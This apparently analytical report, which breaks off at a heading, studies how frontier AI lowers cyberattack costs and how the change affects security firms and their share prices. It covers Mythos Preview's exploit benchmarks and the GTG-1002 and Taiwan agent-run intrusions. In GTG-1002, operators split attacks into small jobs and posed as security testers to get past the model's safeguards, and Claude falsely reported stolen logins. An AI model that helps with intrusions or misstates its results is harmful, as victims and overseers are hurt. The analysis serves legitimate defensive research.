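# Does frontier AI make cyberattacks cheap enough to change the security industry and the value of its firms?

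## Background: what an attack costs, what security firms sell, and how share-price reactions are measured

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who break in to steal, spy or extort. The research firm Gartner (2025) forecast that customers would spend about $240 billion on cybersecurity in 2026, with $121 billion going to software, $93 billion to services and $26 billion to network security.

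Many investors and some security firms now think that AI changes the economics of the security industry. They argue that AI lowers the cost of attacking computers, that cheaper attacks change what security firms can sell and which of them survive, and that share prices move to reflect the change. Any of these three steps could fail while the others hold. For instance, hacking could get cheaper without cybercrime becoming much more profitable, or investors could sell the wrong shares.

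This report is mostly about frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given date. They often work as AI agents, using software tools and taking many steps towards a goal with little human input.

### What an attacker pays for

A criminal who breaks into companies for money has expenses before any income. The attacker first has to choose a target, which means learning who runs which software and who could afford to pay. The attacker then needs a way in, which may be a stolen password or a vulnerability, a flaw in software that can be used to break its security. To use a vulnerability, someone has to build an exploit, the working code or method that turns the flaw into access or damage. The first machine the attacker reaches is often unimportant, so the attacker has to move through the network to machines that hold something valuable without setting off alarms. The last step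 is to make money from the attack, which can involve selling data, extorting a ransom, and getting stolen money out of reach of the police.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) collects public evidence on exploit prices. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5–7 million for an iPhone zero-day (a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists) and up to $3 million for one in the Chrome browser. Those prices are for exclusive, reliable, working exploits rather than for a bug alone.

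Most intruders pay far less than that because they have cheaper ways in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 breach report, in which attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 20% of breaches, abused credentials in 22% and phishing (fraudulent messages) in 16%. The incident-response firm Mandiant found that vulnerabilities accounted for 33% of its own investigations in which it could identify the route. Cheaper exploits would therefore directly affect roughly a fifth to a third of break-ins. They would affect the rest only if they became cheaper than a stolen password, which can cost very little.

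### The break-even condition

Suppose the attacker pays C for each attempt, and an attempt succeeds with probability p. A success brings in a prize V, but cashing in costs M. The expected profit per attempt is then p(V − M) − C, and the attack pays when

V > C/p + M.

The right-hand side is the break-even prize, the least an attacker must expect to take from a victim for an attack to cover its costs. C/p is the attacker's average spending on attempts per success. At p = 5%, a success takes twenty attempts on average, so the attacker pays for nineteen failures as well as the attempt that works.

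The numbers below are invented. They hold p at 5% and M at $15,000 and change only the cost of hacking.

| Cost per attempt (C) | Attempts per success (C/p) | Cashing in (M) | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $400,000 | $15,000 | $415,000 |
| $500 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

Cutting the cost of hacking, C, from $20,000 to $500 makes many smaller victims worth attacking. C falls fortyfold, but the break-even prize falls less than seventeenfold because the cost of cashing in, M, does not change. Its share of the total cost rises from under 4% to 60%, so further cuts in C help the attacker less and less. Halving C to $250 lowers the break-even prize from $25,000 to $20,000, while halving M instead lowers it to $17,500. Even if hacking were free, attacking a victim worth less than $15,000 would not break even.

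*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar condition in its game-theory model. An attack pays when the reward times the chance of getting past the defence exceeds the cost of launching it, which is the same inequality without M. To make attacks unprofitable, a defender must therefore block at least a share equal to 1 minus the cost divided by the reward. If the reward is $100,000 and an attack costs $20,000, blocking 80% is enough. If the attack costs $500, the defender has to block 99.5%. This need for stronger defence is the best argument security firms have for expecting to gain from cheaper attacks.

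*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker's gain as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the one-off cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. The one-off cost explains why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. An exploit that costs $1 million (again an invented figure) adds $100 to the cost of each attempt if the attacker uses it 10,000 times, and $20,000 if there are only 50 targets. Carlini and colleagues point out that software with 10,000 users is easier to attack than software with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. If AI makes the one-off cost small, obscure products become worth attacking, and they are usually the worst defended.

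They wrote in May 2025 and assumed that models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. That assumption now looks outdated, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of candidate vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers in 2026 and built exploits on its own. Their argument about M has held up better. Criminals use generic extortion because working out what each victim would pay most to protect takes too much human time, and a language model can do that reading. On a public archive of half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, their language model found over 600 passwords, against slightly more than 300 for a conventional scanning tool, and raised fewer false alarms. However, it cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with about $1.50 for the conventional tool.

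*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) goes further, describing a prototype that ran a whole extortion attack for about $0.70 in model fees. The paper predicts that criminals will turn to smaller victims they once thought unprofitable. Both results come from researchers' demonstrations, and the $0.70 covers only computing, not laundering the ransom or protection from arrest. Still, if AI did bring M down to $1,000 in the example above, with C at $500, the break-even prize would drop to $11,000. Whether AI makes crime much cheaper overall may depend more on M than on hacking itself.

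The condition describes thieves better than government spies. A government that wants another country's secrets isn't looking for a profit, and V has no obvious monetary value for its hackers.

### What security firms sell

The security industry is made up of rather different businesses. In *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) divided it into 19 sectors and found that average valuations ranged from $32 million for spam-filtering start-ups to $447 million for private-cloud start-ups. They concluded that investors should treat the sectors individually.

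| Product | What it does | Firms that sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint protection | Watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder and shuts the intruder out | CrowdStrike, SentinelOne |
| Firewalls and network security | Controls which traffic may pass between machines, offices and the internet | Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Zscaler |
| Identity | Checks who is logging in and limits what each account may do | Okta, SailPoint |
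| Code scanning | Searches a company's own software for vulnerabilities before release | Snyk, Veracode, Checkmarx |
| Incident response | Sends specialists to investigate a break-in and get the victim running again | Mandiant (part of Google) |

Incident response is mostly paid expert labour. Customers generally buy the other products and services by subscription, so security firms report annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of their current subscriptions. A new three-year contract for $300,000 adds $100,000 to ARR. Firms also report net new ARR, the amount by which ARR grew during a quarter. CrowdStrike (2025) reported ARR of $4.92 billion at the end of October 2025, up 23% in a year, and net new ARR of $265 million for the quarter, up 73%. The two growth rates are easy to confuse, but the second varies far more because it compares one quarter's additions with those of the same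 quarter a year before.

Subscriptions also delay the effect of lost customers on ARR, whereas share prices can fall in an afternoon. A customer who decides an AI tool can replace its code scanner will usually wait for the contract to run out, so the loss may reach ARR a year or more after the decision.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Security firms can lose sales when AI does work that customers used to buy from them (the substitution effect). They can also gain sales when AI frightens customers into buying more protection (the demand effect). The two effects should fall on different products.

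Code scanning is the security product that AI could most obviously replace. On February 20, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that searches a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, and security shares dropped. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorted the industry by its exposure to the tool. The tool competes directly with code scanners and with the analysts who sort through scanners' findings by hand. Because it reads code before release, it cannot detect an intruder moving through a live network, a badly configured server or a stolen login. By this account, endpoint, network and identity firms had lost no business to it.

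Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* agrees about the products and adds that AI companies can win customers by bundling. If a subscription the customer already pays for includes a good enough scanner, the finance department will stop paying for a specialist one, even if the specialist one is better. Microsoft and Amazon have taken business from security firms this way before. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, expects the market to stay the same size while the value moves to other companies.

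CSIS expects the work of security operations centres, the teams that watch for alarms and respond to them, to continue without interruption, but Forrester expects AI companies to automate that too. This disagreement matters because alarm handling and detection are close to the core of what the endpoint firms sell. CSIS assessed one tool as it stood in February 2026, and cautioned that later AI could affect firms that this tool had not.

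The demand effect should help endpoint protection, network security, identity and incident response, which stop or contain live attacks. The evidence for this effect is modest. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey in which about seven in ten chief information security officers named AI as their top priority for new spending, but their budgets rose only 5%, against 4% the year before. One of the two AI uses the survey singled out was automating security operations, which looks as much like substituting AI for existing security work as spending driven by fear of attackers.

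Other figures are more optimistic. Gartner later forecast that total security spending would grow 12.7% in 2026, and Software Strategies Blog's summary compared this with median growth of 17.3% at 17 public companies. The listed firms may be taking business from everyone else, in which case their growth is a poor guide to total demand. Gartner (2026) also expects a new category, the protection of companies' own AI systems, to grow 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion. That implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, a little over 1% of the market.

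Vendors describe the demand effect with more confidence, but they profit when customers believe in it. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a 32% rise in quarterly net new ARR, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, called the quarter "the Mythos moment". In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported a rise of 51%. The growth is a fact, but the claim that AI-driven threats caused it is the company's interpretation, and a firm winning customers from rivals would report the same numbers.

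### How an event study works

Economists who want to know whether some news moved a share use an event study, a test of whether the share moved by more than the market explains. They first estimate how the share normally follows the market, from a stretch of ordinary trading before the news. This gives two numbers: a, the share's usual daily drift, and b, how strongly it responds when the market moves. The abnormal return on a given day is

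abnormal return = R_i − (a_i + b_i R_m),

where R_i is the return on share i that day and R_m the return on the market. Adding the abnormal returns over a short window gives the cumulative abnormal return.

A hypothetical security firm has a = 0.02% and b = 1.2, and bad news comes out on a day when the whole market is falling.

| Day | Market | Share | Predicted | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
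| Before | −0.5% | −1.0% | −0.58% | −0.42% |
| News | −2.0% | −6.0% | −2.38% | −3.62% |
| After | +0.5% | +1.0% | +0.62% | +0.38% |
| Sum | | −6.0% | −2.34% | −3.66% |

The news accounts for at most 3.66 points of the 6% fall a headline would report, and even that may be chance. If the share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day for no particular reason, it will vary by about 3.5% over three days (2% times the square root of three). The measured effect is barely larger than that, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is roughly twice the typical variation. Event studies therefore average over many cases. *Stock Reactions to Cybersecurity Product Introductions* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 product launches and rightly describes its sample as preliminary.

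The researcher also has to choose the window, the days over which to measure the share-price reaction. *Analysing The Impact Of A DDoS Attack Announcement On Victim Stock Prices* (2018), a study of attacks that flood a website with traffic, starts its windows a day before the announcement in case the news has leaked, and ends them up to ten days after. Longer windows capture slow reactions but also the effects of more unrelated news.

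Unrelated news makes it hard to measure how share prices react to AI announcements, which come in quick succession. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) studies two Chinese models that shook technology shares. The DeepSeek model came out on January 20, 2025, but the paper dates the market's reaction to January 24–27, after analysts had digested the model's claimed low cost. Other news could also have moved prices over those four days. The paper reports plain price changes and doesn't try to isolate the effect of either release, so the 35.1% fall it gives for the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI after the release of the second model, Kimi K3, includes the effect of any other news in that period.

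Its comparison across firms is more useful. Zhipu AI's shares fell steeply, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also own large AI laboratories, had no significant losses. According to the paper, this pattern is a clue to what investors feared. The same comparison can be made for security shares. Fear of substitution alone would explain why code-scanning firms fell in February 2026, but not why Okta, an identity firm, fell too. Forrester calls this "sentiment contagion"; the more general term is spillover, the effect of news about one firm on the share prices of others.

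Spillover also weakens the statistical evidence. Twenty security firms that fall on the same day because of the same announcement provide closer to one observation than twenty. In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, a study of cyber incidents, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) apply a standard correction for this and another for the extra volatility that the news itself brings. After both corrections, an average loss that had looked statistically significant no longer is. With twenty firms and an average correlation of 0.3 between their abnormal returns, the correction for shared movement shrinks a test statistic of 3, which normally counts as strong evidence, to about 1.

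Changing the benchmark doesn't fix the test. Measuring each firm against an index of security shares subtracts the effect under study, because the announcement moved the index too. Using the whole market as the benchmark keeps that effect, but the result then includes everything else that affected software companies that week. For example, Anthropic released its code-scanning tool within weeks of its plugin for legal work, which had already set off a sell-off in software shares.

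## Claude Mythos Preview: what it costs to find a flaw and build an exploit

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Anthropic thought it was too good at hacking for general release, so it gave access only to selected organisations for defensive work. Its testers published the costs of many of their experiments, and outside groups have since published more figures. These can replace some of the invented numbers in the previous section.

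### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's security researchers gave the model very little help. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They pointed each copy of the model at a different file so that hundreds of copies wouldn't all find the same bug, and began with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final copy filtered out trivial reports.

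A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls and known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. In the break-even condition, C was under $20 per run and p was about one in a thousand for that flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost roughly $10,000 and also found several vulnerabilities. The researchers thought the one they describe in detail would be hard to turn into an exploit.

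The exploit figures come from a different exercise, in which the researchers gave the model 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One exploit cost under $1,000 and took half a day. Another, which combined two flaws, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The researchers chose these two because they best demonstrated the model's abilities, so they may have cost more than the average success. But neither price includes failed attempts, and both exploits need a permission that most well-secured machines switch off.

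Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has broken into one part of the program, so none of the 181 exploits would have worked as it stood against a real Firefox user.

Carlini and colleagues also report failures. In several thousand scans of Linux, the model found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of defence. It also found a serious flaw in software that separates customers' machines in the cloud, but couldn't build a working exploit for it. From results like these, they conclude that hard barriers still help, while defences that only make an attack tedious lose much of their value against a model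 that can keep working through the tedious steps.

### What outsiders measured

Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in its reputation, so outside tests matter. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. They gave each model a description of the flaw and Google's fix for it, then scored how far the model got through 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. They used automatic checks for the scoring because a model's own report of success can be false.

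Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight public models did so in the main test, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did once when run in OpenAI's own coding tool. A Mythos run cost $204 on average, against $30 for Opus 4.7. Three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 per exploited flaw, including failed runs. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, so on this narrow task the model cost about a seventh of that reward.

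The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, evaluated Mythos Preview on single skills and whole attacks. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version, which AISI tested in May, finished it in 6 of 10.

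AISI gave no price for these runs, so this is a rough estimate. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run on this network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. If Mythos Preview cost seven times as much, as it did per run on ExploitBench, a run would cost about $600 and a successful takeover about $2,000. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 to $5,000 at $100 to $250 an hour. By this estimate, the model was at most moderately cheaper than an expert in April, and the version AISI tested in May cost half as much. Attackers mostly gain scale, since anyone with the money can run a hundred copies at once but can't easily hire a hundred experts.

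The simulated network was an easy target, with no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against well-defended ones.

The evidence that Mythos Preview beat the earlier trend is stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. It put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less certain of a gain in finding flaws. Companies with access reported far more vulnerabilities, but they also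 spent far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a heavily audited data transfer tool whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms.

The startup AISLE makes the stronger claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a flaw is much easier than finding one, though. Pesoli and colleagues point out that most of the search is over once a tester knows which flaw to look for. The same caution applies to ExploitBench, where every model was given the fix at the start. Its results measure the cost of exploiting a known flaw, which is the relevant cost for attacks on customers who are slow to install updates.

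Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was proportionally larger when the standard defences were switched on. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that on ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws with those defences off, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. On ExploitBench, with the defences on, Mythos Preview produced 18 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Mythos Preview seems to have cut costs most for exploits against well-protected software, which used to be the expensive ones.

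### The bugonomics model

The costs given so far cover only running the AI model. In their model of what they call "bugonomics", Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of a search for flaws into five stages. The first three columns below follow their model. The last column is an inference about which stages an attacker would have to pay for.

| Stage | Symbol | Work | Does an attacker pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
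| Generation | C_G | Running the model to produce candidate reports | Yes |
| Validation | C_V | Reproducing each report and removing duplicates | Partly, since a working exploit proves itself |
| Proof of impact | C_I | Showing that an attacker could really use the flaw | Yes, and to a higher standard |
| Remediation | C_R | Writing and testing a fix | No |
| Triage | C_T | Reviewing, prioritising and shipping the fix | No |

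A validated finding is a report that turns out to describe a genuine security vulnerability. Its cost is

cost per validated finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N × s),

where N is the number of candidate reports and s is the share that pass validation. If the searcher also wants proof that the flaw is exploitable, C_I goes into the numerator and the share that prove exploitable, e, goes into the denominator.

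The best public figures for s come from Firefox. Opus 4.6 searched the browser's code early in 2026, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities, so s is about 20%. Carlini and colleagues note that all 112 reports described real bugs. The other 90 presumably had no bearing on security, but someone still had to read them to find that out.

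Anthropic didn't publish what that search cost. Suppose the model bill was $20,000 and an expert spent an hour on each report at $150 an hour, both within the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues use for illustration. Validating the 112 reports then costs $16,800, which brings the total to $36,800, or about $1,670 for each of the 22 validated findings.

| Case | Model bill (C_G) | Validation (C_V) | Accepted reports | Cost per validated finding |
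|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20,000 | $16,800 | 22 of 112 | $1,673 |
| Model ten times cheaper | $2,000 | $16,800 | 22 of 112 | $855 |
| Ten times cheaper, half as accurate | $2,000 | $16,800 | 11 of 112 | $1,709 |

Cutting the model bill by 90% only halves the cost of a finding, because the expert's time costs the same. If the cheaper model is also half as accurate, the saving disappears. Proving a finding's impact adds to the cost. If an expert in the starting case spends eight hours on this for each of the 22 findings, and half prove exploitable, the cost per exploitable finding rises to $63,200 / 11, or about $5,700.

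In the OpenBSD search, the cost of a reported finding is easily confused with the cost of a confirmed flaw. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" findings to mean between 24 and 48, which puts the model bill at $417 to $833 per reported finding. That is often a fair price for a lead, but Anthropic didn't publish how many findings were confirmed or how long checking them took.

Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits also affects C_V and C_I, not just the attack itself. When a model can demonstrate the damage, an expert doesn't have to work out whether a report is serious. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and identifying dangerous flaws more accurately.

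### Why exploit chains still cost millions

In 2024, the broker Crowdfense offered up to $5 million for a way into Android phones, up to $3.5 million for the Safari browser and $3–5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage. Exploiting a known Chrome flaw on ExploitBench cost $1,400, about two thousand times less than the $3 million Crowdfense offered for Chrome, but the two figures are for very different goods.

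The broker wants a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, but ExploitBench supplied a known flaw and its fix. The broker also wants an exploit chain, a series of exploits that gets through the layers of defence one by one. The ExploitBench exploits got through one component, and an attacker would still have had to escape Chrome's outer sandbox. The chain also has to work on many versions of the target without being noticed. Pesoli and colleagues therefore treat price as depending on usefulness, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the buyer's alternatives, while production cost limits supply but doesn't set the price.

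A reasonable objection is that if models can build chains as well as single exploits, chains will stop being scarce and their price should eventually fall. Mythos Preview has gone some way towards that. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which it linked two to four flaws into a working Linux exploit. In one browser test, it wrote the first exploit by itself, then worked with the researchers to build a chain that ran from a web page to the core of the operating system. Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability to assemble complete attacks worried them most.

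But defenders can use the same models, and brokers can no longer sell a flaw once it is fixed. Broker prices rose in the years before 2024 because companies had made their products harder to break into. Cheaper searching could push the price of exploit chains that still work up or down, depending on whether attackers or defenders search more. The obvious check would be broker prices from after April 2026, but none of the sources here has them.

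The arrival of cheap exploits for known flaws probably matters more to most criminals, who never paid such prices. In the last section's example with only 50 targets, a $1 million exploit added $20,000 to the cost of each attempt, whereas a $2,000 exploit adds $40.

### A $0.70 ransom attack and a $100,000 code-breaking project

The lowest figure in this debate, $0.70 for an extortion attack, is an estimate from *Ransomware 3.0*. Researchers at New York University built a prototype that surveyed a computer, picked out sensitive files, chose how to attack them and wrote a personalised ransom note. They ran it on free open models, counted 23,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) and calculated what those tokens would cost at the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.

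The $0.70 ransomware attack started on a machine that the attacker had already broken into. It didn't try to spread to other machines or evade security software, and it left out negotiation and payment. The smaller of the two models wrote a correct encryption routine in only one of eight runs, and victims have little reason to pay if their files can't be recovered. So the $0.70 covers only the part of an attack that was already fairly cheap, since gangs had long rented out ready-made ransomware to other criminals.

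HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes it as experimental. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard when Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves its key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The work took about 60 hours and about $100,000 in model fees, The Hacker News (2026) reported, and the person who occasionally guided the model wasn't a specialist in that kind of cryptography.

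No criminal could have earned that $100,000 back, because no working system used HAWK and its larger versions remain impractical to attack even with the new method. But the result suggests that money can now buy some original research that used to depend on a small number of specialists, which probably matters more to governments than to criminals.

### Newer models and open-weight models

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but other companies were not far behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested models jointly with AISI, found that by August four publicly available closed models had completed AISI's 32-step attack (CAISI, 2026). The best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's successor model, Mythos 5, came out in June and was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, scoring 36.7% against 29.2% on a test of complete attacks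 by the security firm Irregular.

Criminals may care more about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer can't monitor how people use such a model or withdraw it, and users can often remove its refusals. AISI found that the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus. But DeepSeek's model got less far, performing worse than a mid-range closed model from seven months earlier.

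The table combines ExploitBench scores from CAISI and Mosk with results on AISI's network. The score is the share of ladder steps a model reached.

| Model | Released (2026) | Open-weight? | ExploitBench score | 32-step attack completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April, restricted | No | 57% | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No | 41% | 3 of 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | May | No | 38% | not reported |
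| GLM-5.2 | June | Yes | 21–24% | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 | July | Yes | 32% | 1 of 10 |

A lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still well short of that level. It ran code of its choice on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20. But it completed the network attack once, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 could solve some of the firm's complete-attack test, on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. AISI warned that the earlier lag might not predict how fast open models would catch up with the jump in April.

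### What laboratory costs leave out

Nearly all of these figures are model fees. They leave out the cost of building the test set-ups, the cost of the contractors Anthropic paid to check reports before sending them to software makers, and most of the failed campaigns. Pesoli and colleagues note that the published results come mainly from well-funded organisations with good reasons to report success, so the typical search may well be worse value than the published ones.

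The government testers switched off the safeguards on the American models to see what they could do at full strength, but an attacker has to get around those safeguards, risk losing the account, or settle for a less capable open-weight model. Carlini and colleagues warn that their exploits would probably break on a Linux system built with different settings, so a criminal with fifty victims may have to pay for some of the work more than once.

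Defenders could change the attacker's costs more than any of this, because they lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. On the earlier guess of $600 a run, a takeover costs $2,000 on average when 3 attempts in 10 succeed. If alarms and a competent security team cut that to 3 in 100, it costs $20,000. These figures exclude the cost of getting into the network, because AISI's test began with the attacker already inside. They also exclude the cost of turning a takeover into money, which no laboratory has measured. If M is $15,000, the invented figure from the last section, the attacker would need a prize of $17,000 to break even against the undefended network and $35,000 against the defended one.

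## Intrusions run with AI models, from GTG-1002 to Taiwan

Laboratory tests measure attacks on undefended targets. Since 2025, AI companies, security firms and the Taiwanese government have also described real break-ins in which AI models did much of the work. These accounts contain hardly any prices, but most give some idea of how much human labour an attack took, how many targets it reached and how often it worked. For each case, we can therefore ask which part of the break-even condition, V > C/p + M, AI changed: the cost of an attempt (C), its chance of success (p) or the cost of cashing in (M).

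### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that some of its customers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

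The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude, so no single job looked suspicious. They told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work.

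People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and the use of stolen logins on further machines, and decided which data to take. Anthropic gave typical times for two stages of the work.

| Stage | Claude's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

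In these two stages the operator worked one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes Claude worked. The change was in the cost of labour, which is part of C. In an invented example, an intrusion attempt used to take 100 hours of skilled work at $150 an hour, or $15,000. If people now do 10–20% of that work, their time costs $1,500 to $3,000. If "a handful" of successes means four out of 30, the group needed 7.5 attempts per success, and its labour cost per success fell from $112,500 to between $11,250 and $22,500, plus the cost of the model.

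The real saving is probably smaller, because Claude often made false claims. It said it had obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed. If checking took ten hours per target, labour would cost $3,000 to $4,500 per attempt, up to twice as much as without checking. The need to check results also limits the savings from using AI to search for software flaws.

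Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests a rise in p, the chance that an attack succeeds. Four successes in 30 would be about 13%, and there is no figure for the same group's success rate without AI. A lack of improvement may not matter to a spy agency, which is usually limited by how many skilled people it can put to work. It gains from attacking more targets with the same staff, even if it fails as often as before.

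Anthropic could see the attackers' activity because Claude runs on its computers. It could not have seen an attack that used a downloaded model. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it found them and warned the victims.

### The Taiwan intrusion

In August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream described a campaign in which AI agents ran most of an attack on a government in Asia. The Financial Times identified the victim as Taiwan. Dream had obtained about 1,400 of the agents' working files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the attackers used two free agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. In 12 waves over about four days in early July, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts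 and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

CNN reported in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) that the attack also reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies. The nuclear agency seems to have suffered little harm, since Dream described only a scan for vulnerabilities there.

Taiwan has confirmed part of this. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs said that attackers overseas had used AI agents, including OpenClaw, against government agencies in July, and that the agencies had dealt with the attack (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The statement, as reported, doesn't include Dream's counts of accounts and records, and Dream refused to show Reuters its data. The ministry also didn't name a country (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *AI agents used in cyberattacks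 on Taiwan government websites*). Experts suspect China, partly because documents linked to the attack were in simplified Chinese.

The ministry and Dream also differ on how much the agents did alone. Dream described a system that chose its next steps without human intervention, and Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, called the incident the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code-security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator must at least have picked the target and set the goal. The ministry's account deserves more weight than the headlines, since the ministry investigated the affected systems and doesn't sell protection against AI agents.

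Dream sells protection, and its blog post said that the cost of running a competent attack "has collapsed". Neither the Reuters nor the CNN report gives a cost or names the language model behind the agents, so any estimate is a rough guess. Twelve waves of at most eight agents make at most 96 agent sessions. If each had cost $46, the price of a full run on AISI's simulated network with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, the model bill would have been about $4,400, or $52 for each cracked account. The true bill could easily be several times higher or lower, and this estimate excludes the cost of the people who built and supervised the system.

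If Dream's account is right, the attackers gained most clearly in speed and in the number of targets they could work on at once. Its strategy chief, Amir Becker, said that the agents looked for new techniques when something blocked them. That behavior would also raise p, but he gave no failure rate to test this against.

### What criminals gained

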